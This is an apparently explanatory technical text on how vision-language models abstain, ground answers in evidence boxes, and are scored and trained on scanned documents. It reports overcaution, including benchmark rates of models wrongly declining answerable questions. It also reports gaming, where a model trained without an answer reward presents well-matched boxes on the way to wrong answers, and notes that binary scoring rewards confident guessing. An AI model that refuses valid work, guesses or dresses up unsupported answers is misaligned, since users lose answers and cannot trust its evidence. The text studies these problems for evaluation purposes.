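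The rate at which a model refuses invalid tasks is meaningless without the rate at which it answers valid ones, and vice versa, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by always refusing and on the second by always answering. Averaging the two rates doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that always refuses still scores 50%.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, pair each solvable question with an unsolvable version and give credit only if the model handles both correctly. Their measure, dual accuracy, is

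dual accuracy = (1 ÷ N) × Σ rᵢaᵢ

where N is the number of pairs, rᵢ is 1 if the model answers the solvable version of pair i correctly, and aᵢ is 1 if it declines the unsolvable one. Each is otherwise 0. Always answering and always refusing both score zero.

Scoring questions in pairs also shows how often a model handles both versions correctly, which separate rates can't. Suppose two models each get 80% of the solvable questions right and decline 80% of the unsolvable ones. If the first model fails both versions whenever it fails one, its dual accuracy is 80%, but if the second never fails both, its dual accuracy is 60%. The second model more often gives the same kind of response to both versions, which suggests that it isn't responding to the evidence that changed.

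The benchmark, MM-UPD, has 2,095 unsolvable multiple-choice questions: 820 lack the correct option, 919 have options that all belong to another question, and 356 have an image that belongs to another question. In the missing-option part, GPT-4o got 83.2% of the original questions right, but its dual accuracy, the share of pairs where it handled both the original and the unsolvable version correctly, was 45.6%. Dual accuracy rose to 59.3% when the prompt told the model to choose "None of the above" if every option was wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got more of the original questions right than GPT-4o (88.7%) but had lower dual accuracy (32.2%). Newer models have replaced both, but *Dr. No* (2026) still reports dual accuracy on MM-UPD, and *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) pairs feasible and infeasible requests for models that also generate images.

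The answerable and unanswerable versions of a test question must differ only in the evidence. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier to spot MM-UPD's unsolvable questions from the text alone. It was right 90% of the time overall and 99.8% of the time for missing options. In TUBench, another benchmark, some questions were made unanswerable by blanking table cells, and a classifier that saw only the image identified 99.7% of the tables correctly. This doesn't prove that the tested models used such clues, but a model trained on similar data could learn to decline whenever a table has a blank cell. A fairer test would blank a cell in both versions and ask about that cell in only one.

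VeriOCRBench's valid tasks aren't versions of its invalid ones, so it can show that a model refuses too much but not whether the model responds to a particular change. A developer could test this with the sales report by asking for South's second-quarter revenue on a clean scan and on the smudged one. The correct reply for the clean scan is 2,754. For the smudged scan, the scoring should accept either "I don't know" or a reply that gives the three legible digits.

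### Results for newer models

He and Chen's benchmark, VAD-R, covers models from the second half of 2026, unlike MM-AQA and VeriOCRBench. These include Qwen3.8-27B, from a family introduced in August, and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test set has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions about unedited photographs. Questions are typically unanswerable because the detail is too small or something blocks it. He and Chen ran each model once with the question alone and once with an instruction to say only whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

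| Model | Unanswerable questions declined: question alone | Unanswerable questions declined: asked to judge | Answerable questions wrongly declined: asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

The newer models still answered most unanswerable questions when nobody told them a question might be unanswerable. Qwen3.8-27B declined no more of them than Qwen3.6-27B, from April, which declined 23.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 10 of 21 unanswerable questions about text or symbols, but only 5 of 63 that required counting objects. The samples were small and consisted of photographs, so the rates for scanned tables could be quite different.

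The high scores for judging whether a question is answerable are probably inflated. The benchmark includes an unanswerable question only if Qwen3.6-27B judged it unanswerable, which removed cases that a similar model would misjudge. A human reviewer also found 6 wrong labels and one borderline case among 100 test questions.

A developer could ask the model the judging question before every request, but declining every time it answers no would reject many answerable questions. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would decline 48 of those and about 220 of the 950 answerable ones, so 82% of its abstentions would be false. Qwen3.8-27B would decline 43 unanswerable questions and about 64 answerable ones, so 60% of its abstentions would be false. When either model answers no, it is better to enlarge the relevant cell and read it again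 than to decline.

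## Showing the region an answer rests on

After enlarging and rereading a cell, an assistant can also draw a box around the evidence region, the part of the image its answer is based on. For South's second-quarter revenue, the region is one table cell and the row and column headings that identify it. A box makes an answer quicker to check, so hedging is worthwhile more often. However, a box can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

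### What a box can seem to prove

A user who sees a number and a box may conclude that the box contains the evidence, that the model used this evidence, and that the answer is correct. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. In these examples the scan is clean, and South's true figure is 2,754.

| What is false | Example |
|---|---|
| The box contains the evidence | The model reads 2,754 from the right cell, but the box lands on another row because the program didn't convert the coordinates to the original image size. |
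| The model used the evidence | The user asks whether the chart's axis starts at zero. The model says yes because most axes do, and it boxes the 0 at the foot of the axis. |
| The answer is correct | The model boxes and reads the right cell, but mistakes the 5 for an 8 and answers 2,784. |

A user can look at the page to check whether the box surrounds South's cell and whether that cell contains 2,754. If both are true, 2,754 is the right answer however the model arrived at it. The user can't see whether the model used that cell to produce its answer. This matters less to someone who checks every answer than to a developer who needs the model to be right when nobody checks.

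### How a system produces the region

The most direct method is to have the model write the corner coordinates of a box around the region. It generates these coordinates like any other text, so the position can be plausible but wrong, just as a digit in its answer can be.

Another method is to have the model quote the words it relied on, such as a table row, and use other software to find them on the page. The model then doesn't have to estimate positions, but this method doesn't work for the East bar, which has no text to quote.

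Some models can also zoom in on parts of an image while they reason, and the system can show the user those crops. A crop is more closely linked to the answer than a box added afterwards, because the model received an enlarged copy of that area. But the model still has the full image and may ignore the crop. In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model called DeepEyes answered 89.1% of the questions correctly on V*, a test of visual perception, although only 57% of its zooms were accurate, which they call the illusion of "thinking with images".

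They then trained their own model, ViRL, rewarding each crop that overlapped a reference region and penalizing misses and redundant crops. Its crops improved, but it answered 90.1% of the V* questions correctly, only a point more than DeepEyes. Most of the right answers on this test apparently didn't require accurate zooms.

### Scoring the overlap

Researchers usually score a box by comparing it with one that people or software have marked as correct. The standard measure is intersection over union:

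IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Many tests accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose the correct box is a table cell 100 pixels wide and 30 tall, or 3,000 square pixels. The model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too low. The two boxes share 100 × 20 = 2,000 square pixels and together cover 3,000 + 3,000 − 2,000 = 4,000, so the IoU is 0.5. The model's box passes even though it cuts off the top third of the cell. A box around the whole row, 600 pixels wide, would probably be more helpful to a user because it shows the entire number and the row heading, but it fails with an IoU of only 3,000 ÷ 18,000, or 0.17.

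When an answer needs several regions, tests also count missing and surplus boxes. Recall is the share of the correct regions that the model's boxes match, precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a correct region, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that marks the one correct region and one irrelevant region has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

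### Right answers with wrong boxes

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, applied this kind of scoring on a large scale in September 2026. They took 295,554 questions about 237,418 document images from existing datasets and linked each answer to one element of the page, such as a paragraph, table or picture. To find the element, they covered each candidate in turn and measured how much less likely the known answer became according to Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

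Δ = log(perplexity with the element covered) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of an answer. If covering a table halves the typical probability of each token in the answer, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers chose the element with the highest Δ as the evidence region. They dropped a question if its highest Δ was below 0.1 or too close to the second highest. On a sample from DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, the remaining regions matched human annotators' choices 98.9% of the time.

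The researchers tested 16 open models on the finished benchmark. These results are for its DocVQA questions and include a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers trained on DocAttriBench. An answer and its box count as "both right" if each scores above 0.5.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9% | 41.8% | 29.3% |
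| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on DocAttriBench | 61.9% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

Qwen3-VL-32B was the best of the general-purpose models, yet roughly 60% of its correct answers came without a correct box. Training made the smaller model's boxes about five times better but lowered its answer accuracy by almost six points. Its answers improved on other parts of the benchmark, so better boxes don't consistently raise or lower answer accuracy.

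Not knowing the answer explains only some of the bad boxes. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B the correct answer and asked only for its location, its average box F1 across the benchmark rose by about seven points, to 46.8%.

DocAttriBench treats a table as a single element, so a system can score perfectly without showing which cell an answer came from. The correct box for South's revenue would surround the whole table, and the user would have to find the right cell among twelve.

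### Quoting the evidence instead of writing coordinates

Models may be able to locate the evidence for an answer and still be bad at writing its coordinates. In July 2026, Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested this in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, using six open models and 719 questions about documents with a median length of 34 pages. Each model answered the questions twice, once giving coordinates for the evidence and once quoting it word for word. To locate the quotations, software divided each page into blocks, turned the quotations and images of the blocks into lists of numbers that represent their content, and matched each quotation to a similar block.

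When the models gave coordinates for their evidence, no model's boxes matched more than 8.1% of the necessary evidence, and 82 to 97% of the right answers lacked adequate evidence. When they quoted the evidence instead, evidence recall was 25.9 to 46.9%, and the share of right answers without adequate evidence fell to 39 to 65%. Answer quality barely changed for five of the models, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.2 points, mostly on questions that needed calculation.

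The models could often locate evidence roughly but not precisely. Using coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page for 30.7% of the necessary evidence, but its boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.1 for only 5.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had an evidence recall of 68.9% with coordinates in published results on the same benchmark, so the open models may simply lack training in this format.

The matching software may also have contributed to the improvement, since it searches the document itself. Searching with the question alone gave a recall of 23 to 29%. Searching with the question and the model's own answer gave 33 to 43%, which was higher than with quotations for three of the six models. A system can therefore find a reasonably good region after answering by looking for text that resembles the answer. That region may well contain the evidence, but it reveals little about what the model used.

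The software always returns a block, so even an invented quotation gets a box around something similar. Liu, Zhang and Xiao suggest using the similarity score to reject poor matches. The method can find a figure only through text such as its caption, so for the East bar it could at best put a box around the whole sales chart.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-VL-8B quote better evidence. For each response, a second model looked at the retrieved regions and gave scores from 0 to 5 for the answer (a), the relevance of the evidence (e) and how completely it covered what the answer needed (k):

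reward = (a ÷ 5) × (e + k) ÷ 10

A perfect answer with a relevance of 4 and a coverage of 2 scores 0.6, and a completely wrong answer scores 0, however good its evidence. Training raised strict attributed accuracy, the share of responses with both a good answer and good evidence, from 22.4% to 33.8%.

Much of this gain came from citing more regions. The trained model cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers cut its list of regions to the original length, its advantage in recall disappeared. A separate judge rated the evidence as more relevant overall, so some of the extra regions were useful, but users have about twice as many boxes to look through.

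### Rewarding a box at every step

A single box at the end doesn't show how a model got from the page to its answer. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Look as You Think*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to attach a box to each reasoning step that refers to the page. For the gap between East and North, it would box one bar, then the other, and then subtract. The training starts with a small set of worked examples that people have checked, then uses reinforcement learning with four rewards:

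- **Answer:** the average of two scores, one for a match with the correct answer and one for the share of its words that appear in the response.
- **Steps:** up to 1 point for boxes that match the text of their steps and don't repeat one another.
- **Final box:** 1 point if it is on the right page and has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct region.
- **Format:** 1 point for the required layout and −1 otherwise.

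The reward for the steps is the unusual part:

step reward = (M + D) ÷ 2 if the answer is good enough, and 0 otherwise

To calculate M, a separate model compares each step's text with the crop inside its box and gives a similarity score. M is 1 if every score is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if no two boxes overlap by more than a set limit. If three steps score 0.45, 0.38 and 0.22 and their boxes don't overlap, M is 0 and D is 1, so the reward is 0.5. Without D, the model could satisfy M by drawing the same large box at every step.

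On single Wikipedia pages, the share of correct final boxes rose from 0.8% to 53.7%, and the share of correct answers from 69.4% to 73.6%. An experiment with several candidate pages shows why the reward also depends on the answer. The full method got 64.5% of the answers right and scored 71.8% for the quality of its steps. When the researchers removed the rewards for the answer and the final box, and no longer required a good answer for the step reward, the model learned to present well-matched boxes on the way to wrong answers. Its step score rose to 81.7%, but its share of correct answers fell to 31.7%.

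The step reward also can't establish that the model used what is in a box, because the separate model checks only whether the text and the crop match. A model could earn the same reward by settling on its answer first and then looking for suitable crops.

### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it used a region of the image. Each layer of a language model assigns attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each earlier token, including the visual tokens. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these weights with evidence regions that people had marked. The early layers attended mostly to the text, while the deeper ones concentrated on small areas of the image. These areas tended to contain the evidence even when the model's answer was wrong.

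In one of their examples, a model attended to the relevant area but still declined to answer, which is a false abstention. In another, the model named something that wasn't in the image, probably because the words often occur together. A box based on attention would have marked the right area both times.

The researchers used the finding to improve answers. They took the attention from the layers that were best at locating evidence, smoothed it into a mask and darkened the rest of the image:

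new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5m) × old pixel

Here m is the strength of attention at that point. A pixel with m = 1 keeps its brightness, and one with m = 0 loses half of it. With this version of the image, the two Qwen and two Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points in accuracy on four sets of questions about text in images. The mask adds no information to the image, so the original must have contained enough to answer these additional questions correctly. The LLaVA and InternVL models improved too, but their masks came from a Qwen model's attention, so their gains don't show that their own attention had found the evidence.

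Attention to a region is still only indirect evidence that the model used it. A layer can take information from the right cell that later layers don't use, which would explain how a model can attend to a cell containing 2,754 and write another number.

### Covering the region to see if the answer changes

A more direct test is to cover the region and ask again. If the model still gives South's revenue as 2,754 when a grey rectangle hides the cell, its first answer may not have depended on the cell. This is the earlier test of removing the whole image, applied to one part of it.

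Covering any part of a page can affect a model's answer, so De Grandis and colleagues compared covering the evidence region with covering a random region of the same size. They also tried hiding everything except the evidence. They measured the average change in the log probability of each token in the correct answer.

| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence region | +0.061 | +0.107 |
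| The page with the evidence covered | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| The page with a random region covered | −0.232 | −0.178 |

A change of −0.914 means the typical token became about 40% as likely as before, compared with 79% when the researchers covered a random region. The Qwen result is partly circular, because they had chosen the regions by how much covering them affected the same model. They did not use InternVL to choose the regions, so its result is better evidence that the regions matter.

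These are averages, and the test can mislead about a single answer. The answer may stay the same even though the model used South's cell the first time, because the model can work out the value from the column total once the cell is hidden. A yes-or-no answer can also stay the same by luck. Conversely, the answer may change because the rectangle looks odd or hides something else the model needs, such as a row heading. A box around the whole page would pass easily, since covering the page removes everything. It would also pass the reverse test, because the page alone is enough to answer the question, so a developer also has to check that the box is small.

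As with whole images, changing the evidence is often more informative than hiding it. If a developer edits the cell to 2,354 and the answer becomes 2,354, the model has evidently read the cell. If it still answers 2,754, it is relying on something else. The edit should match the original typeface and sharpness, and the developer should update or remove the column total so that it doesn't conflict with the new figure. Neither test shows that the original answer was correct, because a model that reads every 5 as an 8 depends on the cell but still misreads it.

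### Evidence that doesn't fit in one box

DocAttriBench filters out questions whose evidence is scattered over several regions, repeated on the page or missing from it. Its scores therefore describe the cases that best suit a single box, but users will also ask the kinds of questions it filters out.

Even to read the height of the East bar, a reader also needs the axis labels and the note that units are in thousands. Separate boxes for these are better than one large box. Suppose a comparison rests on two table cells of 3,000 square pixels each, at opposite corners of an area 600 by 200 pixels. One box around both covers 120,000 square pixels, and only 5% of that is evidence. The assistant can number the separate boxes and refer to them: "East (1) is about 42 on the axis (2)."

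A box is less useful when the answer rests on a trend across a whole chart. If the user asks whether sales rose steadily over ten years, all ten points are evidence, so the correct box surrounds the whole line. That box could have a perfect IoU and still barely help the user check the answer. Marking only the first and last points would show that sales rose overall, but not that they rose steadily. The assistant would do better to mark any year in which sales fell, or to list the ten readings so the user can compare them with the line.

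When something is absent from an image, there is no region to box. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, October 2026) addresses this with a system that judges whether a photograph supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. If the photograph supports the claim, the system boxes the supporting content, and if it contradicts the claim, the system boxes what the photograph shows instead. It gives no box for an undecided claim, because nothing in the picture settles it.

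The same approach works for the sales report. If a user says that North's bar is the shortest and it isn't, the assistant can box a shorter one. If a user asks for West's fourth-quarter revenue, it can box the column headings and say, "The table covers only these three quarters." The user can then see where the assistant looked and confirm that there is no fourth-quarter heading. The box can't prove that the figure isn't elsewhere in a long document, so the assistant should also list the pages it searched.

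### Whether a visible region helps people catch errors

People like accurate highlights, but this doesn't mean highlights help them catch more mistakes. In a small study in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), participants rated highlighted image regions 3.81 out of 5 for helpfulness when the region was right and 2.26 when it was wrong. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), people compared two models that gave the same correct caption but highlighted different regions. They found the model with better-placed highlights more trustworthy in 49.9% of comparisons and the other model in 33.1%.

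Highlighting can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question and the matching parts of the answer. The highlights cut the time people took to check an answer from 62 seconds to 47 and helped them recognise right answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

The effect depends on what accompanies the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation. The last row of the table is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

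| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

People shown the explanation missed far more errors but were better at accepting right answers, so overall accuracy hardly differed. The paragraphs saved time without this increase in missed errors, although the full article may still be better for answers that draw on several parts of the text.

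*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also supports showing evidence without a verdict. When an AI fact-checker's own judgment was right, people who saw only its evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without its help. When its judgment was wrong, the evidence did no significant harm. Its verdicts and explanations helped when they were right but hurt when they were wrong.

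People also have to look at the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants in an experiment may be more diligent than someone processing hundreds of invoices. Clinicians and others who helped design *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that highlights evidence in ultrasound reports, worried that the highlights would encourage users to skim and miss errors.

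Most of these experiments used text, and none asked people to find misread numbers on scanned pages. A box should help when the model has found the right cell but misread a digit, because it shows the user the correct digit. It could mislead the user when the model has read the wrong cell. If the assistant gives North's 1,850 as South's revenue and boxes North's cell, the number in the box matches the answer, and a user who compares only the digits will accept it. People made this kind of mistake in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), where 60 to 65% of users' errors came from accepting a plausible response whose explanation didn't answer the question.

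Showing the row and column headings would make it easier to notice a value taken from the wrong row. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the value, the exact text, its location, its row and column, the confidence, and the results of any consistency checks. It also recommends counting how many machine errors reviewers correct, how many they accept, and how many correct values they change. A developer could collect these counts with and without boxes, and separately for misread digits and wrong cells, since an average over both could hide a benefit for one and harm for the other.

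## Training a model to abstain when the evidence is poor

Boxes and hedges help users catch wrong readings. Developers can also make wrong readings less common by training a model to abstain when it can't read something, but the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing instead.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I can't read it." A guess with any chance of being right then scores higher on average than abstaining. If the smudged digit in South's cell has a 40% chance of being an 8, answering 2,784 scores 0.4 points on average, while abstaining scores 0.

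Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mainly at OpenAI, that giving no credit for "I don't know" helps explain why models still invent facts after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier cost rule with c set to t ÷ (1 − t), so a guess pays only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

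Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive into a model. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers a question several times, and software compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives five replies about the smudged cell: one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and one abstention.

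| Reply | Advantage if errors earn 0 | Advantage if errors earn −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Abstention | −0.5 | +0.9 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages the abstention as much as the wrong guesses. With the penalty, training encourages the abstention, and the four guesses have a negative advantage on average. Training still encourages the lucky guess most, so a developer needs many examples for the penalty to outweigh the effect of luck.

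VL-Calibration also penalises misplaced confidence, and OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that an image was missing. Liu and colleagues' reward for evidence regions gives a completely wrong answer 0 rather than a negative score, so it doesn't make abstaining better than guessing.

### Abstention that depends on the image

Penalizing errors can teach a model to decline questions without teaching it to check the image. If every training question about fourth-quarter revenue is unanswerable, the model may learn to decline such questions even when the table includes the fourth quarter. Grounded abstention means declining because of what the image does or doesn't show.

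To teach a model to abstain, a developer can pair the same question with an image that contains the answer and one that doesn't. *Semantic Flip* (2026) describes two ways to create unanswerable examples for questions about video. One keeps the video and adds a question that can't be answered from it. The other keeps the question and uses editing software to erase the object the question is about. Erasing the object is better for teaching a model to base its abstention on what it sees, because the wording stays the same and the model can tell only from the picture that the answer is missing.

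### KIE-HVQA: labelling what is legible

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to distinguish legible characters from illegible ones. Their dataset, KIE-HVQA, has 2,000 training samples and 400 test samples based on documents such as receipts, invoices and identity cards. For many samples, software located the characters in an answer and damaged some at random, for example by blurring or covering them. Several vision-language models then judged whether each damaged character was still visible.

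Each character falls into one of three groups, which determine what the trained model should do:

- copy a clear character
- copy a partly hidden character that a person could still recognise, and list it as damaged
- leave a space for an unreadable character

If the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful" are unreadable, the correct transcription is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". Scoring the model against that transcription removes the reward for lucky guesses. If the smudge completely hides South's third digit, answering 5 counts as an error even if the page originally had a 5.

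The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples, with reasoning generated by GPT-4o and the text-only model DeepSeek-R1. They then used GRPO with the reward

reward = c₁U + c₂L + c₃F

Here U scores the characters listed as damaged, L the clear characters and F the final text, and the three c values are weights. Each score is a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

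The edit distance counts the same character changes as the character error rate. If the correct text is "2,7 4" and the model writes "2,784", one character of five is wrong, so F is 0.8. This is a mild penalty for an invented digit, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so small differences can have a strong effect.

| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
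|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained model, worked examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The fully trained model scored about 28 points higher than GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o reads ordinary documents well, but here it did worse on clear characters than on damaged ones, probably because it had trouble sorting characters into separate lists, which the trained model had practised. The gap therefore doesn't show how many fewer digits the trained model invents, and the scores also don't show how often it leaves a space for a digit that a person could read.

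Most of the improvement seems to come from the worked examples, since reinforcement learning added only about 6 points. The exact gain over the original model is uncertain because the published results for the small Qwen model and the 72B version are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

The training had little effect on ordinary reading. On three groups of questions from the OCRBench benchmark, the model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training.

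### TIDE: training with blank and wrong images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, address a different problem, in which the whole image is blank or unrelated to the question. Their method, TIDE, starts from an explanation of why ordinary training does little to prevent mirages:

extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or both the question and the image V. Suppose 95% of charts have an axis that starts at zero. A model that ignores the chart has an extra loss of only about 0.2 when the question is whether the axis starts at zero. The extra loss is 4.6 when the question is about the value of a bar with 100 equally likely values. Ordinary training therefore does little to teach a model to use the image when the answer is easy to guess. It also includes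 no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

The first stage of TIDE trains only the projector, the part that converts visual tokens for the language model. It compares each question with five sets of images, one of them correct, and gives each set a similarity score s. The loss is

loss = −log [exp(s₀ ÷ 0.2) ÷ Σ exp(sₖ ÷ 0.2)]

where s₀ is the score of the correct set and the sum covers all five. If all five score the same, the loss is 1.61. If the correct set scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, it falls to 0.43. This teaches the model to match questions with images, but not what to say when nothing matches.

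The second stage trains small add-on weights, called adapters, in the language model. It uses 3,000 questions, each shown with four kinds of image:

- the correct image, with the normal answer as the target
- a black image
- a genuine image of a similar kind, such as another scanned document
- an image from a different field

The target for the last three is a refusal that says the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

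The researchers trained ten base models in a total of 15 runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The models answered as if the image were valid for 45.0 to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9 to 18.1% afterwards. The automated judge tended to overcount these answers, so the true rates are probably lower.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

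| What the model saw | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from a different field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of a similar kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images that resembled the right one remained the main weakness. This is a concern for office work, where a user is much more likely to attach last year's sales report by mistake than a black page.

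False abstention varied from 3.5 to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs. The lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, came from an InternVL3-8B run that also declined 44.3% of the valid questions. A developer therefore can't expect one model to match both the best mirage rate and the best false abstention rate in the paper.

After training, a developer can make refusals rarer by lowering the score of the token that both refusals start with. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

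Further experiments show which examples taught the model to decline. These used only the second stage of TIDE, on one Qwen model.

| Training examples | Mirages on blank and wrong images | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

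Training on unanswerable questions about correct images did little to help with blank or wrong ones. This is good evidence that TIDE teaches more than a general habit of refusing, because the refusals have to depend on the image. Training with black images eliminated mirages on black images but not on wrong ones, so learning to notice one kind of bad image doesn't necessarily help with another.

The first stage may not contribute much. On the same questions, the Qwen run with both stages had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 29.2%, no better overall than the second stage alone. The first stage did help somewhat on MMStar, a benchmark not used for training. The mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with both stages, and to 7.3% with the second stage alone.

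### ReFrain: a veto on a frozen model

Training a model to abstain can make it fail questions it used to get right. ReFrain leaves the model unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested it on MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark where some questions lack the correct option, have unrelated options or come with the wrong image. Every question included a "none of the above" option, and choosing it counted as a correct abstention when the question was unanswerable.

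ReFrain has three steps:

1. A probe takes the scores that the model gives every token in its vocabulary just before it starts to answer. It combines them into one number, s = w · φ + b, where φ is the list of scores and w and b are values learned from 1,354 labelled examples. A low s suggests that the question is unanswerable.
2. The developer runs the model on separate answerable questions and picks the highest threshold that keeps the loss of correct answers within a set budget. With 2,406 questions and a budget of 0.5%, ReFrain may lose up to 12.
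3. If s is below the threshold, software replaces the answer with "none of the above". Otherwise, the answer stays as it was.

ReFrain can therefore remove a correct answer, but it can't replace one with a wrong option or correct an answer that was already wrong.

Zhang compared it with several alternatives, all starting from the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B model, which Zhang had first trained to answer this kind of question. The main alternative, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, gives the model a signal about how well the image matches the text and trains it further. Plain abstention training uses labelled answerable and unanswerable questions without that signal.

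| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0 | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Plain abstention training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

Of 5,626 answerable questions, CLIP-UP lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. A user who relied on one of the 62 lost answers would still notice the change.

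The default threshold gives the most correct abstentions but loses almost 300 right answers, so ReFrain's low losses come mainly from how it sets the threshold. Losses can still exceed the budget, as they did on the test set, where the budget was 1% and the loss was 1.24%.

A budget of zero allows a limited guarantee. The calibration data came in 183 groups of questions about related images. If a new group comes from the same source, ReFrain can lose a right answer in it only if that group contains the lowest-scoring right answer of all 184 groups. Each group is equally likely to contain it, so the chance of losing any right answer in the new group is at most 1 in 184, or about 0.54%. The guarantee doesn't apply to scans from a different office.

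Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on 1,728 questions about new science diagrams. With the 0.5% budget, ReFrain abstained correctly 66.05% of the time and lost no right answers, while CLIP-UP did so 33.33% of the time. But plain abstention training reached 70.96% and corrected five answers while losing four, so leaving the model unchanged isn't always better.

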